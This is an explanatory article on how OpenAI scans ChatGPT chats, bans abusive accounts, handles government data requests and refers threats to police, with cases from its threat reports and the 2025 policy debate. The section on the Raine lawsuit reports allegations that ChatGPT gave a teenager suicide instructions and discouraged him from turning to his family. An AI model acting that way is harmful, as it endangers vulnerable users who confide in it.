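# How OpenAI has justified monitoring ChatGPT conversations, banning accounts and referring threats to police

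## How OpenAI checks ChatGPT conversations and what it can disclose

OpenAI, an American company, makes ChatGPT, a chatbot that hundreds of millions of people use to write, study and talk through personal problems. The company scans these conversations for signs of misuse, bans accounts that break its rules and, in a small share of cases, reports the user to the police on its own initiative. It began publishing reports about banned accounts in February 2024 and described its policy on police referrals in August 2025. In 2026, after a shooting in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge, it broadened its criteria for referrals.

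OpenAI justifies reading private conversations and reporting them partly by the terms its users accept and partly by American law. It also relies on a review procedure that it designed and can change.

The terms are broad. In its *Europe privacy policy* (2026), OpenAI tells users that it works to prevent fraud, crime and misuse, "including by monitoring any Content submitted or exchanged on our platforms". It also reserves the right to share personal data, including what a person did on the service, with government authorities on six grounds:

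- to meet a legal obligation
- to defend its own rights or property
- when it decides, in its "sole discretion", that someone has violated its terms, its policies or the law
- to detect or prevent fraud or other illegal activity
- to protect the safety of its products, employees, users or the public
- to protect itself against legal liability

OpenAI's *Privacy policy* (2023) contained a nearly identical list months before the company published anything about the accounts it bans. OpenAI can therefore fairly tell a surprised user that its policy already permitted disclosure. This is a weak justification, though, because the same list would let the company report someone for a breach of its terms that endangers no one. OpenAI does not claim to do that, so the review process must be what keeps police reports rare.

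### From an automatic flag to a police report

OpenAI described its process for checking conversations in *Our commitment to community safety* (28 April 2026). It begins with software that examines what people write and how they behave on the service. Classifiers sort text into categories and flag anything that may break the usage policies, OpenAI's published rules on what people may not do with its products. Reasoning models, language models that work through a problem in steps before giving a result, do some of the same work. Hash matching compares the digital fingerprint of an uploaded file with those of known illegal files, so it catches copies but misses new material. Blocklists hold items that OpenAI or a partner has already decided to block.

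OpenAI wrote in *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) that its classifiers assess text, images and audio in real time. To find child sexual abuse material, it uses Safer, a classifier from the child-protection group Thorn, and blocklists from partners such as the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that traces such material online.

When the software flags an account or a conversation, trained staff review it. They look at the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and any relevant pattern in the user's behaviour over time. OpenAI says these reviewers have limited access to user information, work inside secure systems and owe a duty of confidentiality. It says it uses human reviewers because automated systems may pick up a worrying signal "without fully capturing intent or nuance".

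That reason is a good one, as an invented example shows. Suppose a classifier examines one million conversations, ten of which contain a real plan to hurt someone, and wrongly flags one in every thousand harmless conversations. It will flag about a thousand harmless conversations and, at best, the ten dangerous ones. If OpenAI acted on the flags alone, nearly everyone it punished would be innocent. Staff review guards against this, but it requires reading about a hundred harmless chats for each real threat. Staff must also read widely in each chat, because a murder scene for a novel and a murder plan can look alike in a single message, and only the surrounding conversation tells them apart. This wider reading helps protect users from false accusations but also intrudes further on their privacy.

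Outsiders cannot easily judge how this trade-off works in practice. In its April post, OpenAI did not say how many conversations its tools flag, how many of those its staff read, or how many they dismiss.

Reviewers can dismiss a case, set it aside as low risk, escalate it, or find a breach serious enough for a ban. When they find such a breach, OpenAI aims to cut off access immediately, may close the person's other accounts and tries to stop them from opening new ones. OpenAI can also take milder measures, such as issuing warnings or limiting content sharing. It announced another in October 2026. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically when someone fixates on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*).

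Most cases end there, including most bans for violence, which OpenAI describes as a matter between the company and the user. OpenAI escalates a case when it sees signs of potentially serious real-world harm. Investigators then assess the overall risk against structured criteria, which OpenAI did not list in the post, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. If they conclude that a conversation indicates an "imminent and credible" risk of harm to others, the company notifies law enforcement. This notification is a referral, and the level of risk that triggers it is the referral threshold. OpenAI has revised the threshold since first describing it.

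### Appeals and stored chats

A user who thinks that OpenAI has made a mistake can appeal. In May 2026 the company took appeals by email or through its support service, according to *Transparency & content moderation* (2026). By 29 July it had moved them to a form, according to a later version of the same page, *Trasparenza e moderazione dei contenuti* (2026). OpenAI promises to reverse its action if the appeal succeeds, but says only that it "may" notify the user of its reasons.

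Users in Britain and the European Union have more recourse. OpenAI's *UK Online Safety Act* page sets a target of ten business days for reviewing British reports, appeals and complaints. The EU's law on online platforms, the Digital Services Act, gives people an internal complaints procedure and a path to out-of-court settlement, and OpenAI acknowledges both in its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*.

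These remedies all apply to OpenAI's actions against accounts or content. When OpenAI described the process in April, it mentioned no way to appeal a referral to police, and it is hard to see how an appeal would work afterwards. OpenAI can restore an account, but it cannot undo the disclosure of a user's name to police. A mistaken referral therefore harms the user much more than an error at an earlier stage, which is an argument for a high threshold for referrals.

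What OpenAI can review or disclose also depends on what it still holds. Ordinary chats, including archived ones, stay in an account until the user deletes them, according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. A deleted chat disappears from view immediately, and OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days unless it must keep the chat longer for security or legal reasons, or has already stripped it of identifying details and separated it from the account. Temporary chats don't appear in the user's history unless the user saves them, but OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days "for safety purposes". A file saved to the user's library remains there after the chat that produced it is deleted.

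The 30-day rule matters least in the cases that interest the police. When OpenAI bans an account or a piece of content for breaking the usage policies, it may keep the data to guard against further abuse, and its European policy gives no end date for this. An agency seeking a court order can also ask OpenAI to preserve records. Under the *Government User Data Request Policy* (2026), OpenAI's American company will do so for up to 90 days, and for another 90 on request.

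### Four routes to the authorities

User data reaches the authorities by four routes, which differ in who starts the process and in how much choice OpenAI has.

OpenAI initiates referrals itself, and American law generally leaves that choice to the company. The main American statute, the Stored Communications Act of 1986, generally forbids companies that carry or store messages for the public from handing over the contents. Under one of its exceptions, a provider may give contents to a government body if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury to any person requires disclosure without delay. The exception permits disclosure but does not require it, so OpenAI does not breach the Act by staying silent about a violent conversation, and it cannot cite the Act as the reason it had to report one. In the European Union the choice may be narrower,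 because the Digital Services Act obliges hosting services to report suspected crimes that threaten someone's life or safety.

Congress wrote the Act with email and remote storage in mind, so it is debatable whether it covers chatbots, although OpenAI's own policy cites the Act's section on preserving records. The Act also allows disclosures the user consents to. OpenAI could argue that users consent by accepting its privacy policy, so it would not have to meet the emergency test. A critic would answer that few people read such policies, and that agreeing to a list of six broad grounds for disclosure is weak consent to having one's conversations sent to the police.

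Authorities can compel OpenAI to disclose data by serving a valid subpoena, warrant or other legal demand. OpenAI asks American agencies for at least a subpoena, court order or equivalent before it releases non-content data, and for a warrant or equivalent before it releases what a user wrote or received. Each request must identify the account, the records sought and the period they cover. OpenAI's Irish company serves users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland. It requires a judicially authorised order from the Irish authorities and generally sends other governments through diplomatic channels. OpenAI notifies users before it discloses their data, unless the law forbids notice or the circumstances are exceptional, such as when notice could endanger someone. Its April post described no comparable notice for referrals. OpenAI (2026) sets out a separate procedure for private litigants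 on its page about civil subpoenas.

Police can also make an emergency request without a court order. OpenAI's policy, written in December 2025 and effective from 1 January 2026, allows disclosure where the company believes it is "necessary to prevent an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury". Here too, OpenAI writes that it "may" disclose data, case by case. The officer must describe the emergency, explain why there is no time to obtain legal process and show how the data would help prevent the harm.

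In a referral, no officer has to make a case to OpenAI, because OpenAI's own staff have judged that the danger is real. An emergency request can also concern a risk to anyone, including the user, while the referral threshold concerns harm to other people.

US law requires online providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit clearing house, once they know about it. The law does not require them to look for it, so OpenAI scans for it by choice. The company's *Report on Child Safety Reporting* says that a report may contain the illegal content itself and information about the user responsible and the child. NCMEC reviews the reports and passes them to law enforcement. In *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, published in November 2026, OpenAI released a new detection tool and announced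 support for investigators.

### What the published counts measure

OpenAI publishes half-yearly counts for three of the four routes. Its *Trust & transparency* page gives the number of government requests it received in January–June 2026. The figures for July–December 2024 and July–December 2025 come from two editions of its *Report on Government Requests for User Data*.

| Type of request | Received, July–Dec 2024 | Received, July–Dec 2025 | Data disclosed, July–Dec 2025 | Received, Jan–June 2026 |
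|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-content (name, email, payment details and similar) | 57 | 224 | 146 | 620 |
| Content (what the user put in or got back) | 13 | 75 | 62 | 146 |
| Emergency | 1 | 10 | 1 | 28 |

Between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, non-content and emergency requests nearly tripled and content requests nearly doubled. Police have evidently learned that ChatGPT holds useful records, but OpenAI does not compare the number of requests with the number of users, so it is unclear whether requests per user have risen. The totals are still small for a product of this size. They also exclude US national security demands, which the government allows companies to report only in wide ranges. OpenAI reported a range of 0 to 249 for July–December 2025.

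In the second half of 2025, OpenAI released data in response to 83 per cent of content requests, 65 per cent of non-content requests and one of the ten emergency requests. It did not say why it released nothing for the other nine. It may have judged that they fell short of its standard, or it may have found no matching account. A police claim of urgency was therefore not enough on its own to obtain a user's data. The 2026 figures on the transparency page cover only requests received, so they do not show whether this pattern continued.

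OpenAI sent 126,597 child-safety reports, covering 126,226 pieces of content, to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) in January–June 2026. The number of reports rose 69 per cent from the same months of 2025, when OpenAI sent 75,027 reports covering 74,559 pieces of content. OpenAI notes that it may file several reports about one user or image and that the total includes follow-up reports on the most serious cases, so the figures don't show the number of offenders.

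None of these numbers measures referrals, although a referral may lead the police to seek a warrant, which would appear among the content requests. In October 2026, OpenAI said it had made more than 200 referrals between July and September, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). Police had sent the company 28 emergency requests in the preceding half-year. When somebody may be in danger, OpenAI now appears to contact the police much more often than they contact it.

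## 2024 to 2026: account bans and the public threat reports

OpenAI also uses its monitoring to ban accounts for hacking, scams, influence operations and similar abuse, and it was describing these bans in public threat reports long before it gave a figure for referrals. In the reports, the company explains why it looks at what users write, and the cases show how closely it does so.

### From state hackers to "democratic AI"

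The first report, in February 2024, covered state-affiliated hackers, and banning them needed little defence. In May 2024 OpenAI reported on influence operations, which are deceptive attempts to sway opinion or politics while hiding who is behind them. It exposed five, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops*, and none had found much of an audience. The operators still faced "the old problem of how to get people to fall for it", Ben Nimmo, OpenAI's principal investigator, said in a story carried by Michigan Public (2024). An update in October 2024 covered both hacking and influence operations.

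OpenAI gave a broader reason in February 2025. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, Nimmo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wrote that the company wanted to build "democratic AI". This meant stopping authoritarian regimes from using AI "to amass power and control their citizens" or to coerce other states. It also meant stopping the use of AI for child exploitation, influence operations, scams, spam and cyberattacks. The report's June 2025 edition also covered a deceptive employment scheme involving IT workers.

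OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 networks between the start of its threat report series and October 2025. That month's edition, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, defined democratic AI as AI "shaped by the democratic principles America has always stood for". OpenAI had made the same argument in its March submission to the White House science office, so its justification for bans was also part of its case to the American government about AI policy.

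OpenAI's stated reason has varied since then. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), a post released with its next report on 25 February 2026, it said it shared such findings so that industry and society could recognise and avoid threats. In June it again cited democratic AI and warned of "totalitarianism with AI characteristics". Reports on Russian and Iranian influence operations followed in August and October.

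OpenAI can justify banning a romance scammer without a theory of democracy, but the theory matters when a user has not yet harmed anyone. In the October 2025 report, OpenAI described a user, probably connected to a Chinese government entity, who wanted help writing a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model". The proposed tool would compare transport bookings with police records to warn the authorities when people they classed as Uyghur-related and high-risk were about to travel. The user asked only for help with the proposal, and OpenAI could not confirm that anyone had built the tool. A ban makes sense here if the company's aim is to prevent its models from being used for repression. But the principle concerns the kind of government using the tool as well as what the tool does, and it offers little guidance if police in a democracy ask for help with a similar proposal.

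### The gray-zone argument

In October 2025 OpenAI wrote that a "meaningful share" of threat activity falls into a "gray zone" of requests that could be innocent or abusive, such as translating a text, modifying code or creating a website. OpenAI says it therefore focuses on "patterns of threat actor behavior rather than isolated model interactions", so that it can catch abuse without disrupting ordinary users.

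OpenAI estimated that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times more often than scammers use it to run them. Someone who pastes in a message promising implausible investment returns may be a target checking whether it is a scam, or a scammer trying to improve it. Scammers also pasted in replies they had apparently received from targets and asked the model to continue the conversation. If OpenAI banned everyone who submitted scam-related messages, it could punish more potential victims than scammers.

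The argument is sound, but it commits OpenAI to reading across conversations. If the shopkeeper and the fraudster can make the same request, OpenAI can only tell them apart by what else they have asked, which other accounts they run or what they do elsewhere online. OpenAI's cases include such evidence. Its investigators noticed that a Russian-speaking user developing malicious software kept returning to the same code in different conversations. They also noticed Korean-language accounts that were active in narrow time windows, each apparently used for one kind of task. In a Chinese-language case, someone had reportedly used the email address behind a ChatGPT account to send phishing messages, which trick people into giving up passwords or other access.

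OpenAI could use some of these clues, such as login times and email addresses, to narrow its search without anyone reading a chat. But investigators or their software have to examine the content of two conversations to tell whether they concern the same code. They also have to examine a user's history before they can know it is innocent. Under the gray-zone argument, one odd request isn't enough for a ban, but all of the user's other requests become relevant.

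The user's apparent identity can also be part of the pattern. One user whom OpenAI banned for apparent links to Chinese government entities had asked for summaries of the day's news relevant to China, including on the anniversary of the Tiananmen Square massacre. A journalist might make the same request, and OpenAI compared some of this activity to an ordinary internet search.

### The campaign against Sanae Takaichi

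A case in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), the February 2026 report, shows what the company can learn by following one user over time. In mid-October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan an operation to discredit Sanae Takaichi, the Japanese politician who is now prime minister. She had publicly criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia, a region of northern China. The user proposed a plan with six parts:

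- post and amplify negative comments about her
- attack her position on immigrants, using fake email accounts to send Japanese politicians complaints from supposed foreign residents
- create online pressure over the cost of living, through fake accounts and local internet users
- accuse her of far-right leanings
- stir up anger about American tariffs, to draw attention away from relations with China
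- spread positive comments about conditions in Inner Mongolia

ChatGPT refused to advise on the plan, and the user paused. At the end of October, the same user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. The status report covered every part of the plan except Inner Mongolia and included a claim that operators had asked Japanese influencers for support. OpenAI concluded that the operation had apparently gone ahead without its model.

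The status report also listed hashtags. Investigators found one of them, meaning "right-wing symbiont", on X, Pixiv and Blogspot from late October, alongside memes about Takaichi's supposed far-right connections. Hardly anyone had seen the memes; the most popular one on Pixiv had 108 views, and no video on a related YouTube channel had more than four. The user reported that the platforms had taken down almost 200 of the operation's accounts in its first few days.

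The user's other requests included periodic reports on what the user called "cyber special operations" against critics of the Chinese Communist Party, with references to more than 100 tactics. One report put the number of operators in the user's province at 300. According to the user, operators had posed as American immigration officials to intimidate a dissident and forged documents from a US county court. The user also said they had spread a fake obituary of the dissident Jie Lijian, which OpenAI found matched a 2023 Voice of America story. OpenAI acknowledged that it could neither prove nor disprove all of the user's claims.

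OpenAI banned the account, traced what it could on the open internet and published the case. Neither the refusal nor the ban stopped the campaign, which was already under way when the user returned. OpenAI learned about the campaign because it could connect the request it refused in mid-October with the editing job two weeks later. Read separately, they would have looked like a failed attempt and ordinary office work. The delay in banning the account also let someone who had proposed a plainly abusive plan keep using ChatGPT for those two weeks.

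### "Dark Clark" and the sharing of information

OpenAI announced its most far-reaching case on 8 October 2026, in *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*. It had banned Russian accounts behind an operation it called "Dark Clark", which aimed mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors. They ran a supposed research centre through an invented person named Mia Clark, and its local employees apparently did not know they were working for Russians, as Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*.

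The operators claimed that in May 2026 they posed as an education authority in Lima and told schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera. Bandera is a hero to some Ukrainian nationalists, but many Poles revile him because his movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one such event took place. After a Polish news site covered the story, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested barring Bandera's supporters from entry, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

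Because of that reaction, OpenAI placed "Dark Clark" in Category 5 of the Breakout Scale, the first operation it had put in that category. OpenAI uses the scale, published by the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, to grade how far an influence operation spreads.

| Category | How far the operation spreads | An example from OpenAI's reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One community or platform | "Tech and Tariffs", China, June 2026 |
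| 2 | Several communities on one platform, or one community on several | Comments by the Iranian operation "Bogus Bylines", October 2026 |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms | "Fish Food", a Russian content farm, February 2026 |
| 4 | Mainstream media | Articles by "Bogus Bylines", October 2026 |
| 5 | A public figure takes up the story | "Dark Clark", Russia, October 2026 |
| 6 | A policy response, violence or other concrete action | None |

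The scale measures how far a story spreads, not how many people it persuades. OpenAI also warned that the operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with.

OpenAI shared information on the Russian and Iranian cases with the relevant authorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). This differs from referring an individual who threatens violence, because the subject is an organised operation and an attack does not have to be imminent. OpenAI also gives industry partners "indicators", traces that help them recognise the same actor on their own services. It uses other companies' findings too. A report by its competitor Anthropic allowed OpenAI to link the operation described there to one that OpenAI had banned in 2024.

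### How much harm the bans prevented

OpenAI's own findings weaken the claim that bans prevent much harm. In October 2025, OpenAI found no evidence that its models had given hackers new offensive capabilities. The models had refused openly malicious requests and had mainly helped hackers work faster and write more fluently. Banned users can also return or switch to other services. "Stop News", a Russian operation that OpenAI exposed in October 2024, returned in 2025 and used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently intended for other companies' video models.

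A better defence is that OpenAI learns from monitoring even when a ban achieves little. Nimmo made this case in Axios' *OpenAI finds new Chinese influence campaigns using its tools* (2025), about an operation that had placed articles critical of the United States in Latin American news sites. He said his team could not have connected those articles to the operation's posts on X without seeing how its operators used AI.

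OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), published in August, supports him. A handful of promotional posts written with ChatGPT led investigators to the International Burke Institute, a self-described expert community in Israel. Of 36 articles they sampled from its website, 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* that the institute used the names of real researchers. Its list of affiliates included at least three current and former experts of the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, and none of them had heard of the institute, according to CFR's *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*.

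Exposure can also change how an operation behaves. The French agency VIGINUM found that "Stop News" used far fewer AI-generated images after OpenAI and Meta published reports on it. DiResta (2026) noted in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that it is an open question whether such operations would otherwise have changed many minds. The low view counts in most of OpenAI's cases suggest that they would not have. The Iranian campaign of October 2026 is a reason not to rely on that pattern. It placed almost 100 articles under seven fake bylines, and Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that such an operation would have struggled much more a few years ago.

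The evidence of prevented harm is stronger for scams. In February 2026 OpenAI described a network, very probably in Cambodia, that lured Indonesian men with a fake dating service and was likely defrauding hundreds of victims a month. The network used OpenAI's models to run a flirtatious chatbot, write manipulative messages and translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking staff. Losing those tools would at least interrupt an active fraud. But the estimate of victims rests largely on what the scammers typed, and they may have rebuilt the system with another company's model.

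### Condemning surveillance while reading chats

One group of users in the June 2026 report asked ChatGPT to outline a system that would collect "harmful" posts by "key persons", store logs, analyse videos and send risk notifications. OpenAI presented this as an example of the surveillance it opposes. OpenAI's safety system also examines what people write, keeps some of it and alerts staff to risks. The company publishes some of what it finds. In one report it mentioned a scam worker who gave "scammer" as an occupation when asking for tax advice. In June 2025 it quoted a performance review that Chinese operators had written with ChatGPT, as KPBS (2025) reported.

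OpenAI's monitoring does resemble the surveillance these users wanted to carry out, but there are differences. OpenAI monitors its own service, under terms that disclose the monitoring, whereas the users wanted to track people across social media. It can close an account but cannot arrest anyone. In the Takaichi case, it withheld the user's name, and the dissidents the user described harassing had a strong interest in learning about the harassment. OpenAI's closest reply to the objection is its gray-zone argument, in which it promises to pursue patterns of abuse while leaving everyday users alone.

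That promise describes a purpose, and governments also defend surveillance by citing its purpose. A dissident who uses ChatGPT has to trust that OpenAI will not use the same access against them or pass their messages to someone who can arrest them. Strict limits on who may read a chat and what the company may share would address that worry better than a commitment to democracy does.

### Data centres and OpenAI's own interest

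OpenAI's June report, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), raised a conflict of interest, because OpenAI needs data centres to run its models and many Americans object to having them nearby. The company had banned accounts, likely run from China, that posed as Americans and generated comments and cartoons about data centres raising household electricity bills, a campaign it called "Data Center Bandwagon". In the other campaign, "Tech and Tariffs", users attacked American trade policy. OpenAI connected them to a network on X that falsely claimed ChatGPT users' data had been compromised.

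Journalists noticed that the finding was convenient for OpenAI. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says China-Linked Accounts Fuel US Data Center Pushback* (2026) observed that it echoed recent rhetoric from others in the technology industry. SlashGear's *OpenAI Claims Fake Social Media Accounts Make Americans Hate Data Centers* pointed out that data centres already had a bad reputation in the United States. The headline of PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation that used ChatGPT* said the campaign had "achieved basically nothing". The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, was more receptive. Its *China-Linked Technology Companies Target U.S. AI Companies and Data Centers* (2026) treated the campaign as an attempt to stop a rival from building AI infrastructure.

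OpenAI had already conceded much of the sceptics' case. It called the debate legitimate, accepted that the campaign exploited existing concerns and found no evidence of meaningful spread beyond the campaign's own activity. It wrote that the operation mattered because it showed Chinese operators testing arguments against American AI infrastructure. The bans are easy to defend, since the users hid their location and their posts appeared under false identities. OpenAI's decision to devote a whole report to two campaigns with so little reach is harder to separate from its interests. Bloomberg's headline, in which the accounts "fuel" opposition, shows how easily a finding about a failed campaign can discredit neighbours with real concerns about their bills.

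Outsiders can examine the resulting posts and websites but not the prompts that led OpenAI to them, so they have to take part of each case on trust. The company's record gives some grounds for that trust. In 2024 it placed "Stop News" in Category 3, partly because the operation seemed to have partnerships with British websites. After VIGINUM and other researchers showed that the partnerships were probably fictional, OpenAI published a correction and revised its rating.

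## June to December 2025: the police referral policy, the backlash and Altman's defence

While OpenAI was publishing what its investigators had learned from banned users' chats, its chief executive, Sam Altman, was arguing that courts should have less access to all users' chats. He wanted an "AI privilege", similar to the legal rule that generally stops a court from demanding what a client told a lawyer or a patient told a therapist. Business Insider reported that Altman had raised the idea in 2024, when he told The Atlantic that "maybe there should be" such a privilege for AI. In mid-2025 a copyright lawsuit gave him a reason to press for it.

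### A court order to keep deleted chats

The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI over its use of their articles. On 13 May 2025, a federal magistrate judge granted their request to make the company "preserve and segregate all output log data", which meant keeping even chats that users had deleted. OpenAI objected in *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al* (2025) that the order threatened the privacy of hundreds of millions of people and that no evidence justified it. The company had to suspend its 30-day deletion for consumer accounts and for many developers who build on its models, but not for ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu customers. It wrote in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) that only a small legal and security team could open the stored chats.

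Altman wrote on X that "talking to an AI should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor", according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025), a blog about AI litigation. In July he made the case again on the comedian Theo Von's podcast. He said that people, especially young people, use ChatGPT as a therapist or life coach, yet OpenAI "could be required to produce" those conversations in a lawsuit, which he called "very screwed up". Von replied that he seldom used ChatGPT for this reason, and Altman said that made sense, as Quartz reported. Stronger legal protection would help users and also remove a reason for people like Von to avoid ChatGPT.

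OpenAI's duty to keep new chats indefinitely ended on 26 September 2025, but it still holds a limited set of data from April to September 2025 because the Times has continued to demand it. The publishers later obtained an order for 20 million chats stripped of identifying details, which OpenAI also resisted on privacy grounds. Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, said in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* that a company that really cared about privacy "wouldn't be collecting all this data to begin with". His point is fair for the chats OpenAI keeps by default, but less so for the deleted ones, which OpenAI would have erased if the court had let it.

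### The post of 26 August

OpenAI published its policy on police referrals that summer in a blog post about suicide. Matt and Maria Raine had just sued the company over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam, in April 2025. They alleged that ChatGPT had given him detailed instructions and discouraged him from turning to his family. They also alleged that OpenAI's system had flagged 377 messages for self-harm and that the company had not intervened, according to Ars Technica's *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people"*.

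*Helping people when they need it most* (2025) is mostly about how ChatGPT responds to people in distress, but one paragraph covers users who plan to harm others. When OpenAI's systems detect such a user, they send the conversation to a small team, which can ban the account. If the reviewers find "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others", OpenAI "may refer it to law enforcement". OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for privacy and because of "the uniquely private nature of ChatGPT interactions".

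Privacy alone cannot explain that distinction, because a user who describes a plan to kill a neighbour does so in the same private setting as one who describes a plan for suicide. heise online's *OpenAI reads ChatGPT in case of doubt with* also pointed out that OpenAI could hardly decline to report chats about suicide unless it was aware of them.

There are better reasons for the rule than the one OpenAI gave. The neighbour has not agreed to any risk and cannot protect himself from a plan he knows nothing about, whereas a suicidal adult's own privacy and life are at stake. Fear of a police visit might also stop suicidal people from telling anyone, including a chatbot that would give them a crisis line. But suicidal crises often pass, and many survivors are glad that somebody stepped in. OpenAI relied on ChatGPT to direct such users to help, though it admitted in the same post that the model's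 safeguards can weaken in long conversations. ChatGPT might mention a hotline at first and, many messages later, give an answer it should have refused. Someone who has confided in it for weeks could therefore have the least protection from the model, and under the August policy OpenAI would not alert anyone.

Some users threaten both themselves and others. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse* noted that the post came out amid coverage of a murder-suicide in Connecticut that reports had linked to ChatGPT. Under the policy's wording, the threat to the other person takes priority, so reviewers may refer the user to the police, who may then also learn about the suicidal messages. That priority seems right, but the two kinds of risk are not always easy to separate. Someone might write for hours about wanting to die and only hint at anger towards a parent. The parent's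 safety then depends on how reviewers interpret the hint, because OpenAI contacts nobody if they treat the chat as a self-harm case.

In August 2025, critics worried mainly that OpenAI would report too many people to police. The public did not yet know that in June the company had banned the account of the person who would later carry out the Tumbler Ridge shooting.

### The backlash

Al-Sibai collected the reactions in *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*, an article for the technology site Futurism.

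Many readers objected that armed police can make a mental health crisis worse. "Ah yes involve the police," wrote John Darnielle, a novelist and musician. "That'll surely help." Al-Sibai recalled that police had killed a man earlier that year during a crisis linked to a chatbot. But the objection applies most strongly to calling the police on suicidal people, which OpenAI had said it would not do. When a user seems about to attack somebody, the company has few alternatives to the emergency services. It could at least tell the police that the person appears unwell, but it made no commitment to do so in the August post.

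Al-Sibai raised the risk of "swatting", in which someone makes a false report so that armed officers raid a victim's home. A malicious user could open an account in another person's name and type threats into it. Payment details and internet addresses are harder to fake than a name, and a careful reviewer might notice a mismatch. OpenAI had not explained how it checks users' identities or finds their locations, and it had not answered Futurism's questions when the article appeared.

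Charles McGuinness, an AI developer and blogger, feared that monitoring would expand. He cited Edward Snowden's disclosures about technology companies' cooperation with American surveillance and thought it "not paranoid" to suspect that OpenAI was forwarding interesting chats to the government, but he offered no evidence that it was. His general fear of expansion had more support. Within five weeks OpenAI had announced that it might contact the authorities about suicidal teenagers and had begun sending alerts about them to parents. Both steps have a good purpose, but they show that a company can quickly change a limit that it alone has set.

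Stephen Hardwick, a public defender, warned that defence lawyers, who write about crimes all the time, could lose confidentiality if an AI service might report their queries. OpenAI is unlikely to report a lawyer to police for summarising an old robbery, because the summary should not meet a test of imminent harm. The confidentiality problem starts earlier, when a classifier flags the summary and an OpenAI reviewer reads it. OpenAI promises that its reviewers keep what they read confidential, but that may not satisfy a lawyer who has promised a client confidentiality.

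Ari Cohn, a lawyer at the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free speech group, had little sympathy for the critics. He wrote that people had blamed OpenAI for what unwell users did, sued it and campaigned against it in the press, so this was "the entirely predictable course correction". The Raines' complaint about 377 flagged messages supports his point, since it accuses OpenAI of seeing danger and not acting. But they also accused ChatGPT of encouraging their son, which police referrals would not fix. Another user made that last point more bluntly, complaining that when a product harms people, "we instead call the police".

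The policy also sat awkwardly with Altman's campaign for privilege, as Al-Sibai observed. He had to reconcile the two in September.

### Altman's answer in September

On 10 September the broadcaster Tucker Carlson released an interview with Altman, which The Singju Post (2025) transcribed. Altman said AI privilege was the piece of AI policy he would most like to see passed. He argued that the government cannot get what you tell your doctor or lawyer, and should not be able to get what you tell an AI either.

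Carlson then asked whether OpenAI gave users' information to others only under subpoena. Altman said he would double-check, "but that is my understanding". Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had announced that it might report users to the police on its own initiative. The omission may have been a slip in a long conversation, but it left listeners with the wrong idea about the kind of disclosure that was causing the outcry.

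Altman was more forthcoming about suicide, saying that ChatGPT would give a suicidal user a hotline but "we will not call the authorities for you". He thought it would be "very reasonable" to call them when young people talk seriously about suicide and OpenAI cannot reach their parents, though he stressed that this was not yet the company's final position. He also roughly estimated that, if a tenth of the world uses ChatGPT, perhaps 1,500 of the 15,000 or so people who die by suicide each week had been talking to it. This assumes that ChatGPT users are as likely as anyone else to kill themselves, and it does not measure how many of them mentioned suicide to the chatbot. Fortune (2025) cited a World Health Organization figure of some 720,000 deaths a year, or about 14,000 a week, so his worldwide total is about right.

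Six days later, on 16 September, Altman (2025) presented the possible change as a plan in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, published as bereaved parents testified in Congress. He acknowledged that the principles in the title conflict and explained how OpenAI would choose between them.

Altman put privacy and freedom first for adults. He wrote that conversations with AI should have the same protection as those with doctors and lawyers, and that OpenAI was developing features to keep data private "even from OpenAI employees". Adults could, for example, ask for help with a story that depicts a suicide. He wrote that this protection, like medical and legal privilege, would have exceptions. Automated systems would look for serious misuse, and OpenAI might pass the gravest risks to human reviewers, including threats to someone's life, plans to harm others and society-wide dangers such as a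 massive cybersecurity incident. He did not mention that the reviewers might call the police.

OpenAI put safety first for teenagers. ChatGPT would not discuss suicide with them, even in fiction. If a user under 18 was having suicidal thoughts, OpenAI would try to contact the parents. If it could not reach them, it would contact the authorities "in case of imminent harm".

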